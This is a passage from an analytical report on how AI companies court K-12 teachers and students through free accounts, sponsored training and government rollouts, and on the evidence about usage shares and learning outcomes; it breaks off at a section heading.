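Also on 28 August, Anthropic released a free version for districts, described in its *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). The district accepts one set of terms for everyone, staff use their normal district login, and administrators choose which features and connections to allow. Teachers who have already signed up with a district email address move into the district's account.

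Phillips wrote that education technology companies had for years given teachers free accounts first and then sold districts the controls they need. This fairly described Anthropic in July, when it directed districts that wanted such controls to a discounted paid plan. Six weeks later it offered districts the controls for free, at least until July 2028. Anthropic still benefited from starting with teachers, because a district now considering Claude may find that some of its teachers already rely on it.

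Teachers give up some privacy when their district takes over, because the main owner of the district's account can turn on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats and files. A teacher who has asked Claude for advice about a difficult principal may prefer to keep a personal account. But once the district has verified its email domain, staff can't use a school address to open a new one.

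## Training programmes and partnerships with unions, charities and governments

Free accounts don't help a company much if teachers haven't heard of them or don't trust the company. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic therefore also approach teachers through organisations the teachers already know, such as unions, charities, professional associations and education ministries.

In most of these partnerships, the organisation invites its members to take part, and the company supplies free training, accounts or money. Teachers practise on the company's assistant and take the prompts and lesson materials they make with it back to school. They also report problems to the company, which helps it improve the product. NCCE, an American association for educators who use technology, recommended a new Microsoft programme on its website, described Microsoft as a partner and gave teachers a link to join.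 Teachers will probably take NCCE's recommendation more seriously than an advertisement from Microsoft.

### Anthropic and Teach For All

Teach For All is a network of organisations, such as Teach For India and Teach For Nigeria, that have teachers in schools with few resources. Its partnership with Anthropic, the AI Literacy & Creator Collective, has three parts. The first is a course of six live online sessions on AI, Claude and classroom uses. The second is Claude Connect, where teachers swap prompts and ideas every day. Teach For All describes it as a WhatsApp community with groups for different interests, regions and languages. The third, Claude Lab, gives teachers Claude Pro accounts, monthly sessions with Anthropic's staff and a say in what the company builds next.

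A teacher in Liberia who was new to AI built an interactive climate curriculum within weeks. In Bangladesh, a teacher whose grade 6 and 7 students struggled with basic numeracy made them a maths game with boss battles and a leaderboard. Claude helped to write the game, and games like this are one of the few ways Anthropic's work can reach people under 18.

Anthropic's figure of more than 100,000 teachers and alumni in 63 countries counts everyone who could take part. The participation figures Anthropic published in January 2026 are much lower.

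| What the figure counts | Number | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers and alumni in the network | More than 100,000 | 100% |
| Members of Claude Connect | More than 1,000 | About 1% |
| Educators who attended the first course, in November 2025 | More than 530 | About 0.5% |
| Applications to Claude Lab in its first four days | More than 200 | About 0.2% |

The same person could be counted in each of the last three rows. Even with no overlap, those rows would total only about 1,700 people, or less than 2% of the network. The figures don't show how many teachers attended all six sessions or kept using Claude in their lessons. They come from the programme's first few months, so it may well have grown since.

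The whole network serves more than 1.5 million students, and Axios described the programme as reaching that many. But if each of the 530 educators at the first course taught 100 students, they would teach 53,000 in total, about 3.5% of the students in the network.

Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, told Axios that the teachers are "co-architects" who shape how Claude develops for education. They can talk to the people who build Claude in design sessions and the monthly meetings. But Anthropic's announcement describes only what teachers made with Claude, not any changes to Claude that they suggested. The clearest benefit so far is to Anthropic, which gets classroom reports from more than 60 countries without having to pay researchers to collect them.

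Stephen Jull, who leads Teach For All's work on AI, argues that teachers can now make their own materials and no longer have to depend on software from companies that don't understand their schools. The maths game in Bangladesh is an example. But teachers who work this way depend on Claude instead, and the announcement doesn't say how long their access will last.

### Microsoft, Google and ISTE+ASCD

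Microsoft and Google both work with ISTE+ASCD, an American education nonprofit that serves more than a million educators. In January 2026, Microsoft launched Elevate for Educators, which offers teachers and school leaders worldwide free courses, live training sessions and contact with other teachers. Participants can also earn credentials, including one with ISTE+ASCD. Teachers can show these to a principal or a future employer, which may persuade more of them to finish.

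Google's programme covers only the US but is more ambitious there. ISTE+ASCD (2026) announced in February that Google would offer free training to six million school teachers and university faculty over three years. Google designs and delivers the training with ISTE+ASCD's support. Teachers try Gemini and NotebookLM, learn about bias and responsible use, and can earn certificates.

ISTE+ASCD calls the training "AI literacy training", while Chris Phillips, a vice president at its partner Google, called it "Gemini training" in *Our commitment to make AI training available*. Natasha Singer has observed that "AI literacy" sometimes means learning to use a company's own chatbot, which seems at least partly true here.

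The first batch had more than 20 short sessions, which Google says teachers can fit into a lunch break or combine into a longer workshop. This suits busy teachers but makes it harder to say who has been trained, because a teacher who watches one session and a teacher who works through the series and earns a certificate have both taken part. ISTE+ASCD's *ISTE Training on Google AI Educator Series* also lists modules for school and district leaders.

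Six million educators can sign up, but neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published how many have finished its training.

In September 2024, ISTE+ASCD announced a $10 million grant from Google's charitable arm to teach AI skills to educators and students (ISTE+ASCD, 2024). The grant gives ISTE+ASCD a reason to stay on good terms with Google, though its work with Microsoft should make it less likely to favour either company.

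### The National Academy for AI Instruction

In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced its own training body, the National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding the academy with $23 million over five years, and its other partner is the United Federation of Teachers, the AFT's New York City branch. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported that the academy was meant to close gaps in the use of technology and provide a national model.

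The academy is based in New York and offers workshops, online courses and hands-on training. According to K-12 Dive, it will start with AFT members in K-12 schools and later open to all educators, with particular attention to districts with the greatest needs. Teachers elsewhere can take free webinars through the *National Academy for AI Instruction* page on Share My Lesson, the AFT's site for sharing classroom materials.

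The AFT said all 1.8 million of its members would get access to the academy's free training. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten in the US, which would take an average of 80,000 a year. The AFT doesn't appear to have published how many the academy has trained so far.

The budget is $57.50 for each of the 400,000 teachers. OpenAI is contributing $10 million, or $25 per teacher, with $8 million in cash and the rest in engineering support, computing and technical advice. That is well below the roughly $140 that a high school teacher was worth to Anthropic in the earlier invented example, so the academy may be a cheap way to win future customers.

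No company can expect to win over every teacher it helps train. A teacher might attend a workshop partly funded by Anthropic and leave preferring ChatGPT. The companies may still think the money is well spent, because it earns them goodwill with a large union and helps them catch up with Google, which isn't a partner.

The academy is also more independent of its sponsors than Google's series is. Education Week (2026) reported that teachers train other teachers there, with limited support from the AI companies. Teachers are likely to know which tasks keep their colleagues working in the evenings, and they have less reason than a company's trainers to recommend AI for everything.

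### Iceland, Rwanda and Northern Ireland

A government can give a company access to a whole country's teachers at once. Anthropic launched a national AI education pilot in Iceland, which it calls one of the world's first comprehensive pilots of this kind. It is also working with Rwanda's government and the training company ALX to bring AI education to hundreds of thousands of learners across Africa. Its Teach For All announcement mentions both programmes but gives no results for either, and the figure for Africa is again the number of learners the programme is intended to reach.

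Northern Ireland has published much more information, and both Google and Microsoft have agreements there. One public body, the Education Authority, supports about 1,200 schools, 21,000 teachers and 380,000 students, and its C2k service supplies their technology.

Microsoft (2024) says it started with the free version of Copilot. The Education Authority chose a few innovative teachers to try it. They liked the time it saved, but some had doubts about using it widely. The authority then ran training on writing prompts, which also showed teachers what the paid version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, could do. Microsoft says the teachers soon saw practical benefits in upgrading, such as making PowerPoint presentations and quizzes.

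A trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 80 teachers began in September 2024, and a Gemini trial with 100 teachers ended in May 2025. The Education Authority's *EdIS Newsletter* (2025) counted nearly 650 different uses for Copilot and 558 for Gemini. Google reports more than 600 for Gemini. Teachers found many things to try, but the counts don't measure how useful they were, since a letter to parents counts as much as a term's worth of adapted worksheets.

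In May 2026 the government decided to give every teacher a licence. *Givan announces roll out of AI tools and training* (Department of Education, 2026) put the cost at £10.7 million, including training, or about £510 per teacher. The education minister, Paul Givan, said in a written answer that the rollout would start with school principals in June (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 48102/22-27*). The Education Authority launched the rollout at conferences it held with Microsoft.

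The Department of Education's *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires teachers to complete training before they get a licence for Copilot or Gemini. According to the guidance, both products work within a school's existing folders and permissions, and neither company uses the school's data to train its models. Schools must check any content the assistants produce for accuracy and fairness.

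The guidance also strongly recommends these two products over any others and urges "significant caution" with the rest. A school that wants to use Claude or ChatGPT has to consider whether it needs a formal assessment of the risks to personal data, which the Education Authority has already done for Copilot and Gemini. Few schools will want the extra work. Microsoft and Google, which had early trials, have therefore gained a large advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI, but not over each other, because teachers can compare Copilot with Gemini.

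The Education Authority's *EdIS Newsletter* (2026) reported in June that Google's NotebookLM was available to all secondary school students, whether their school used Google's or Microsoft's software. In the trial, more than half of students rated practice quizzes as the most effective study tool. Google also began a research partnership that connects selected teachers with its engineers and designers, partly to shape Gemini and Google Classroom. Microsoft had a trainer from Elevate help run practical days on Teams, Copilot and its other tools throughout the school year.

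### The ten hours a week that teachers reported saving

Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back* reports that teachers in the six-month Gemini trial said they saved an average of ten hours a week, which would be a fifth of a 50-hour week. They said they spent this time on their students and their own professional development.

Google doesn't explain how the teachers worked out the time they saved. They may have kept records or estimated at the end how long their work would have taken without Gemini, which is hard to do accurately. Google has also reported the result differently, writing in a review of 2025 that educators in Northern Ireland had been saving "up to" ten hours. If half of them saved ten hours and the other half two, "up to ten" would be correct but the average would be six.

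Google's own guide for schools that want to run a trial, *Gemini Pilot* (2025), describes a better way to measure this. It suggests surveys before, during and after the trial. It recommends that teachers log the time they spend on particular tasks for four to eight weeks, both in a group that uses Gemini and in a control group.

A control group matters because teachers' workload can fall during the term for reasons other than Gemini. Suppose teachers using Gemini and a control group without it both spend 15 hours a week on planning, marking and paperwork in September. By December the Gemini group spends nine hours, but the control group spends 12, because teachers now know their classes and have finished their first reports. Gemini has therefore saved three hours a week, though its users might report six. Google doesn't mention a control group in its account of the Northern Ireland trial.

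Teachers also spend time correcting Gemini's mistakes. *AI in NI schools* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the politics site Slugger O'Toole, argues that time savings should be measured after a teacher has checked and corrected the output. A worksheet that takes two minutes to generate and 20 to fix may save no time.

In a survey about Gemini and NotebookLM by the research firm Forrester, respondents from other schools reported a smaller saving, averaging more than four hours a week per teacher. This is also an estimate by users, but it is probably a better guide to what an ordinary teacher can expect. Microsoft says the authority chose keen teachers for its first Copilot trial. If the 100 teachers in the Gemini trial were as keen, they will have got more out of an assistant than most of their colleagues would.

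Northern Ireland's spending could be worthwhile even if teachers save much less than ten hours a week, but only if most of them use their licences. If the £510 per teacher pays for just one school year of 38 weeks, a teacher who saves one hour a week would save 38 hours, at a cost to the government of about £13 an hour.

The evidence on Copilot has similar limits. Slugger O'Toole points out that the supplier paid for the study the Education Authority cites, and that the study recorded participants' beliefs but didn't measure what pupils learnt. In 2024 Microsoft said that research would independently verify Copilot's influence on student outcomes. If Microsoft meant this study, the study did not provide that verification.

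### Is sponsored training marketing?

Critics of these programmes think companies with products to sell shouldn't be training teachers. Route Fifty's *New Google partnership a ‘sizable investment’ in AI for teachers* (2026) reported that Audrey Watters, a long-standing critic of education technology, called the AFT's academy "a gigantic public experiment that no one has asked for". The analyst Alex Sarlin said the technology companies were in a "land-grab moment". The Decoder's *Google wants to provide free Gemini AI training* called Google's series a "clear strategic play".

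Unions, charities and ministers mostly reply that teachers will use AI anyway and need help to use it well. Six in ten American teachers told the EdWeek Research Center that they used it at work, mostly for basic lesson plans and administration. Givan said that many teachers in Northern Ireland were already using public AI tools, and that the government wanted them to do so safely. Richard Culatta, ISTE+ASCD's chief executive, said that knowing how to use AI well "can't be limited to a handful of early adopters".

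AFT president Randi Weingarten also wants teachers to influence how schools use AI. Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, quotes her as saying that AI can improve teaching if educators learn to harness it, set "commonsense guardrails" and put teachers "in the driver's seat". If a union refused the companies' money, it would have to pay for the training itself or let the companies run it.

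This is a good argument for training teachers, but a weaker one for letting a company write the course. Useful training can also promote a company's products. For example, a session on Gemini may save a teacher hours of work and also make them less likely to try Claude. How far training serves the company depends largely on who runs it and which products it covers.

| Programme | Who pays | Who runs the training | Assistants |
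|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Educator Series | Google | Google, with support from ISTE+ASCD | Gemini |
| AI Literacy & Creator Collective | Anthropic provides Claude and staff time | Anthropic and Teach For All | Claude |
| National Academy for AI Instruction | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Teachers, with limited support from the companies | Its sponsors make three rival assistants |
| Northern Ireland's rollout | The government | The Education Authority, with help from suppliers | Copilot and Gemini |

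The criticism applies most strongly to Google's series, because Google writes and delivers lessons about its own products. The academy is better placed to have teachers try the same task in Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, and to discuss when none of them is useful. Northern Ireland can do this with two assistants, but even there a public official has helped with the marketing. Damian Harvey, the interim head of C2k, appears in both companies' promotional accounts of their trials, calling Copilot "a real game changer" in one and urging educators to embrace the opportunity in the other.

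Sponsorship also creates a conflict of interest for the AFT, which negotiates with companies that pay for its academy. In September 2026 the union and Microsoft announced legally enforceable safety terms for schools, after what the union called months of intense negotiations (AFT, 2026). The World Socialist Web Site objected that the union had signed them with one of the academy's funders (*AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft*, 2026). The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict is real, because the AFT has promised to train 400,000 teachers with the companies' money and will find it harder to walk away from negotiations with them.

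## Which assistants teachers and students use

American teenagers use ChatGPT far more than any other assistant, although OpenAI has no school platform. On school devices, Gemini has probably caught up with ChatGPT. Far fewer students use Copilot, and hardly any use Claude. There are no good figures on which assistant American teachers prefer, and the companies' own numbers can't be compared because they measure different things.

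### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools* announces access for more than 708,000 students and educators from the 2026–27 school year. That number is the total of Utah's roughly 680,000 students and 28,000 teachers, so it doesn't measure how many of them use Gemini.

Licences that a district has chosen to buy are slightly better evidence of use. Broward County in Florida deployed 20,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences for students and teachers, according to EdTech Magazine (2026). But districts with at least 20,000 students spend an average of more than $230,000 on completely unused licences for software of all kinds, according to Lightspeed Systems' *2026 EdTech App Report* (2026). Lightspeed sells a tool that finds such licences, so it benefits from reporting a high figure.

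Suppose a district with 10,000 students and 1,000 staff uses all four assistants. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Assistant | Accounts enabled | Students "reached" through trained teachers | People who used it this month | Students who use it in lessons every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11,000 | 6,000 | 3,500 | 900 |
| Copilot | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| ChatGPT | 40 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
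| Claude | 120 | 12,000 | 150 | 0 |

Gemini has the most accounts because an administrator turned it on for everyone. Claude reaches the most students because 120 teachers took Anthropic's training and each teaches 100 students. That total of 12,000 is higher than the district's enrolment because students with two of these teachers are counted twice. ChatGPT has the most monthly users, even though the district gave accounts to only 40 staff, because students open it on their phones. Copilot is used most in lessons because some high school teachers set work in it every week.

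All four companies could truthfully claim to lead in this district. Weekly use in lessons would be the most informative measure for a school, but none of the companies appears to publish it.

### What students say they use

The most useful survey of teenagers comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Pew questioned 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 online between 25 September and 9 October 2025 (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*). It recruited them through their parents, who belonged to a panel chosen mainly by random sampling of home addresses. Pew asked whether they ever used each of six chatbots, and 59% said they used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 14% Copilot. Claude came last with 3%, or roughly 40 of those surveyed.

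A teenager who tried Gemini once and one who uses it every evening would give the same answer to the question, which covers use for any purpose. In the same survey, 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).

The 13- and 14-year-olds in Pew's survey were the only members of Generation Alpha old enough to take part as a group. They used each of the four assistants a little less than older teenagers did, but the order of popularity was the same.

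Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 online from 18 to 26 March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Children who used AI named the tool they used most often, in their own words. Of all the children surveyed, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product.

That 24% covers Gemini, Google Lens (which searches with images) and the AI summaries in Google Search, because the researchers put all three in one category. If half of the children in that category meant Search or Lens, only 12% would use Gemini most.

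The table also includes young adults from a third survey, which Pew Research Center conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026 and reported in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

| Survey and age group | Question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti, 13–17 | Ever use | 59% | 23% | 14% | 3% |
| Faverio and Sidoti, 13–14 only | Ever use | 51% | 20% | 12% | 2% |
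| Common Sense Media, 9–17 | Use most often | 40% | 24%, all Google AI | 2% | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, 18–29 | Ever use | 61% | 30% | 17% | 10% |

Copilot appears much less popular when a survey lets children name only one tool. The comparison is rough because the surveys differ in date and age range, but many students who have used Copilot probably treat it as a second choice. This is a problem for Microsoft if it hopes students will ask for Copilot at work.

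Claude is more popular among young adults than among teenagers, as expected, since Anthropic bars users under 18. But even among people aged 18 to 29, six times as many use ChatGPT as Claude. Most people in that age group left school before Gemini was available there, so their answers can't show whether Google's work in schools wins it adult users.

ChatGPT also leads in other surveys, though the percentages differ. Education Week (2026) reported that in a 2025 survey of minors by Thorn, a children's online safety organisation, 78% had used ChatGPT and 41% had used Gemini. These shares are so far above Pew's that Thorn probably asked a different question or surveyed a different mix of young people. A difference between figures from separate surveys is therefore not good evidence of growth in use.

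### School devices and students' own devices

In the Common Sense survey, 78% of children who use AI do so on their own phone, computer or tablet, and 44% on a school device (they could choose more than one). The difference is smaller for the youngest AI users, aged 9 to 12, of whom 64% use their own device and 47% a school one. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 94% use their own. A district's choice of assistant therefore matters most for children who are too young for OpenAI and Microsoft to accept as users. But Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, so its age limit may not keep many children out.

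When schools block an AI assistant, students often switch to a personal device. The research organisation NORC interviewed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of these, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of that group had then used a personal device to reach AI. That is about a quarter of all the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork.

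Filtering companies such as Lightspeed can see what students do on school devices without relying on students' memory or honesty. Lightspeed analysed anonymised data from millions of devices in the 2025–26 school year and found that 93% of its districts allowed ChatGPT, 93% allowed Gemini and 54% allowed Copilot. Claude isn't on its list. The figures measure access, and "allowed" may only mean that nobody has blocked the site. Nearly half of these districts block Copilot, an obstacle that its rivals mostly don't face.

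Securly, which also sells filtering software, has published counts of actual chats. Its software records which chatbot a student opens on a school device and checks the conversation against the district's rules. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,312 districts from 1 December 2025 to 20 February 2026. Its *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) extends the count to 17 April and 1,454 districts.

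| Chatbot | Share of chats to 20 February | Share of chats to 17 April |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 37.2% |
| Gemini | 21% | 38.7% |
| Securly's own chatbot | 28% | 19.4% |
| Others, including Copilot and MagicSchool | 9% | 4.7% |

Gemini's rise is steeper than it looks, because the second column includes all the chats in the first. Subtracting the first count from the second leaves about 1.06 million chats in the last eight weeks, of which Gemini had 59% and ChatGPT 31%.

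Gemini's gain may be overstated. The "others" category had more than 103,000 chats by February but gained fewer than 2,000 in the next eight weeks, even though Securly had added more products to it. Students are unlikely to have abandoned Copilot, MagicSchool and NotebookLM so quickly. Securly may have changed how it sorts or counts chats, which could account for some of Gemini's gain. The extra districts could also have been heavier users of Gemini.

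Securly's data have other limits. Its customers aren't a random sample of districts, and according to the later page, all 1,454 have Securly's own chatbot turned on, which probably inflates that chatbot's share. The company sells both the chatbot and the monitoring. It reported that about 22% of chats broke a district's rules, mostly when students tried to get AI to complete an assignment, and a district worried by that figure might buy more of its products. But Securly has no obvious reason to favour Gemini over ChatGPT, since its chatbot can run on Google's or OpenAI's models.

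Students' use is also modest. The later count covers 193,603 students, an average of about 133 per district. They had fewer than 12 chats each in four and a half months. Much of students' AI use presumably happens on phones that Securly can't monitor.

Students can chat with an assistant on a school device without using a school account. Those who use Gemini are probably signed in through the school. ChatGPT for Teachers has no student accounts, so most of the ChatGPT chats probably took place on personal accounts or without an account. OpenAI therefore has a large share of use on school devices but little official adoption among students.

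All these data predate August 2026, when Google opened the Gemini tab in Classroom to students of all ages. Use may have risen since, but the tab appears only in districts that had already given students access to Google's AI tools, according to Education Week (2026).

### AI that students meet without choosing it

More children have used AI summaries in search results than have used a chatbot. In the Common Sense Media survey, 75% of children aged 9 to 17 had used or interacted with the summaries, and 67% had used chatbots. Among children aged 9 to 12, the figures were 67% and 58%.

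A child who searches for "why is the sky blue" can get an AI answer without wanting one or knowing that it is AI. The 75% therefore mostly measures how often search engines show AI summaries and whether children notice them. The question covered search engines in general, with Google as the example, so the figure isn't for Google alone.

In the NORC survey, 12% of teenagers said that when they are stuck on schoolwork, they usually turn first to an internet search with an AI summary available, and 10% said an AI app or tool. More said they first ask a teacher or parent (26%) or try to work it out alone (25%). Google may therefore be the first source of AI help for as many students as all the chatbots combined, even if few of them would call themselves Gemini users.

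Schools have limited control over this kind of use. In November 2026 Google said it would not offer K-12 schools a version of Search without AI, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

### What is known about teachers

About six in ten American teachers used AI by 2025, according to surveys by the EdWeek Research Center and Gallup. EdWeek found that the share who used it at least "a little" was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*). Gallup surveyed 2,232 public school teachers from 18 March to 11 April 2025 and asked about nine tasks, such as preparing lessons. It found that 32% used AI for at least one of them every week and 28% did so less often.

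These figures don't separate Gemini from ChatGPT or Copilot, and no recent national survey seems to give each assistant's share among American teachers. Survey results also depend heavily on how the survey defines AI. In an autumn 2023 survey by RAND, a policy research organisation, the tools teachers named most often included virtual learning platforms such as Google Classroom, as well as chatbots, according to Education Week. By that definition, a teacher who only used Classroom to collect homework could count as an AI user and add to Google's lead.

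Most teachers in England rely mainly on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, rather than products made for schools, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* (2026). Only 14% had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, so even teachers who use an assistant may not need it every day. American teachers could well differ, since more products for schools, such as MagicSchool, started in the US.

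### Teachers mostly decide for themselves

In May 2026, Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* covered a Gallup poll of 2,069 public school teachers, carried out between 9 February and 2 March for the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education programmes. Of these teachers, 18% had formal guidance on using AI at work, 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding among staff, and 34% had none.

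Teachers had the least guidance on the more delicate tasks. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 69% of teachers had no guidance on using AI for one-to-one teaching or tutoring, and 58% had none on using it for marking and feedback. Fewer than one in ten had formal guidance on any particular task.

Where teachers did have guidance, it often left the decision to them. Few said it discouraged AI, and the highest share was 10%, for marking. Formal guidance tended to be more encouraging than informal guidance. For making student materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. A district that writes a policy may therefore increase its teachers' use of AI.

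CoSN found that most districts had written guidelines, but Gallup asked about particular tasks. A policy that bans uploading student names may not cover marking essays.

Arman Jaffer, who runs the education company Brisk Teaching, told Axios that AI has so many uses that districts find guidance hard to manage, and that administrators often treat it as an optional tool like Canva or Quizlet. This helps OpenAI and Anthropic, which need individual teachers to sign up. It also helps Google, because a teacher with no instructions may try the Gemini tab already on the screen. Gallup asked about tasks, not products, so its poll doesn't show which effect is larger.

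### Who leads, and whether it lasts

OpenAI leads in overall use by students, and its lead over Google is too large to be explained by differences between surveys. Google probably leads in accounts that schools provide, because so many schools use its software, and in AI that students are given by default. By April 2026, Google also had a narrow lead in chats on school devices in Securly's districts. Microsoft and Anthropic don't lead on any published measure of student use. Either could be doing better among teachers, but nobody has published comparable figures.

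No public data appear to follow the same students over time to show whether they later choose the assistant they used at school. The companies' bet on young users depends on their doing so. Pew first asked teenagers about particular chatbots in 2025. Common Sense plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children each time, so the results could show whether 14-year-olds in 2028 use Gemini more than 14-year-olds did in 2026, but not whether the 2026 group kept using it.

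RAND's American Youth Panel is a standing group that it can survey repeatedly. eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026) reports that the share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, with younger students accounting for most of the increase. These figures cover AI of any kind, so they don't show whether anyone changed assistants. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* uses records of what individual educators did on one platform, which can't show what they did on others.

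A better study would record which assistant each student's school provided and ask the same students a few years later which one they used or paid for. It would also need to compare similar schools that chose different assistants, because students at Google schools may differ in other ways. It is still early for results because Google opened Gemini to American teenagers' school accounts only in June 2024, so the first class that could use it for a full school year graduated in mid-2025.

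## Whether the companies' tools help students learn

Students can learn more with an AI assistant when a teacher or tutor directs how they use it. In trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, students who used Gemini or Copilot this way did better on later tests than students who didn't. The evidence is much weaker for students who use an assistant on their own, and some of it suggests they learn less.

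### Better homework and better knowledge

An assistant can improve a student's work without teaching the student anything. In an invented example, one student does 20 maths problems alone and gets 12 right, while another uses Gemini and gets all 20 right. A week later, they take a 20-question test without AI, and the first gets 13 right and the second gets 9. The homework marks alone would make Gemini look helpful, so the most useful trials test what students know after taking the assistant away.

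The main early warning that chatbots can harm learning came from an experiment in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025. It used GPT-4, a 2023 model, with about 1,000 high school students in four 90-minute maths sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version that gave hints written by teachers. According to a November 2026 evidence review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford's SCALE programme, the ordinary chatbot raised students' marks during practice but lowered their scores by 17% on an exam without AI. The version with hints reduced this harm.

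A newer experiment had a better result with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Middlebury College, where the researchers work, funded the study.

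Most of the AI users asked for explanations or other help with their own work, but about 9% had AI do the work for them. This second group's essays got higher ratings, but the advantage was gone when the students wrote without AI a week later. This fits the warning from Turkey, although the group probably had fewer than ten students. They also chose how to use AI, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

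### What the wider research shows

Walker and colleagues found 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in their March review. Most of the new ones took place in universities, and many haven't been peer reviewed. AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoy learning with AI even when they don't learn more. No study yet shows that gains last long term.

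Five of the studies looked at tools for students in American K-12 schools, but none tested Gemini, Copilot or Claude in the form that schools get. The largest trial followed 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 who practised maths on a computer platform, some with an AI tutor. The tutor slowed students down, and they did no better overall on a later test than those without it. In a trial with 58 high school students, those who used Learn Your Way, an experimental Google tool that turns textbook chapters into interactive lessons, did better than those with a digital textbook, immediately and several days later.

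The evidence is also mixed on whether study modes should hold back answers. In a trial with 90 tenth graders in Taiwan, those who used ChatGPT's study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than both those who gave each other feedback and those who got neither kind of help. But a study of 199 American college students found that they learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. An explained answer may be enough for a college student who wants to learn, but a 14-year-old may just copy it.

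### Google's tutor in British schools

In May and June 2025 Google tested LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for tutoring, on the maths platform Eedi. The seven-week trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When students got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a written hint and others chatted online with a tutor. The tutor in each chat was either a human or LearnLM, and a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it. The type of help was assigned at random.

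Google and Eedi reported these success rates in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because students answered a new question without help. On this measure, LearnLM's lead over written hints shrank from about 28 points to 10. Its lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so it may be no better than a human tutor.

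The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's draft messages with little or no change. When they later reviewed their corrections, they found five factual errors among the 3,617 drafts and nothing harmful. They most often edited drafts because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience, which one reviewer of Guided Learning also complained about. The trial therefore tested LearnLM together with an experienced teacher who could stop it from annoying students, and LearnLM might have done worse alone.

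### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google's larger trial tested Guided Learning, the study mode that schools can use in Gemini. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The students were in grades 7 and 8 and aged 13 or older. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks, and the others had their usual lessons. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion.

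An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) more than the other classes. A gain of this size would move a student in the middle of a group of 100 up about ten places. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large.

This trial is the best evidence for Google's claim that Guided Learning is proven to improve learning. But the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, pair work and a new kind of lesson, so the trial can't separate their effects from Gemini's. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the teachers were essential to the result.

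Students who were already good at maths benefited most. By the trial's estimates, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. If this pattern holds elsewhere, Guided Learning could widen the gap between strong and weak students. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers register trials, lists a similar trial in seven schools in India.

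### Copilot in Nigeria and note-taking in England

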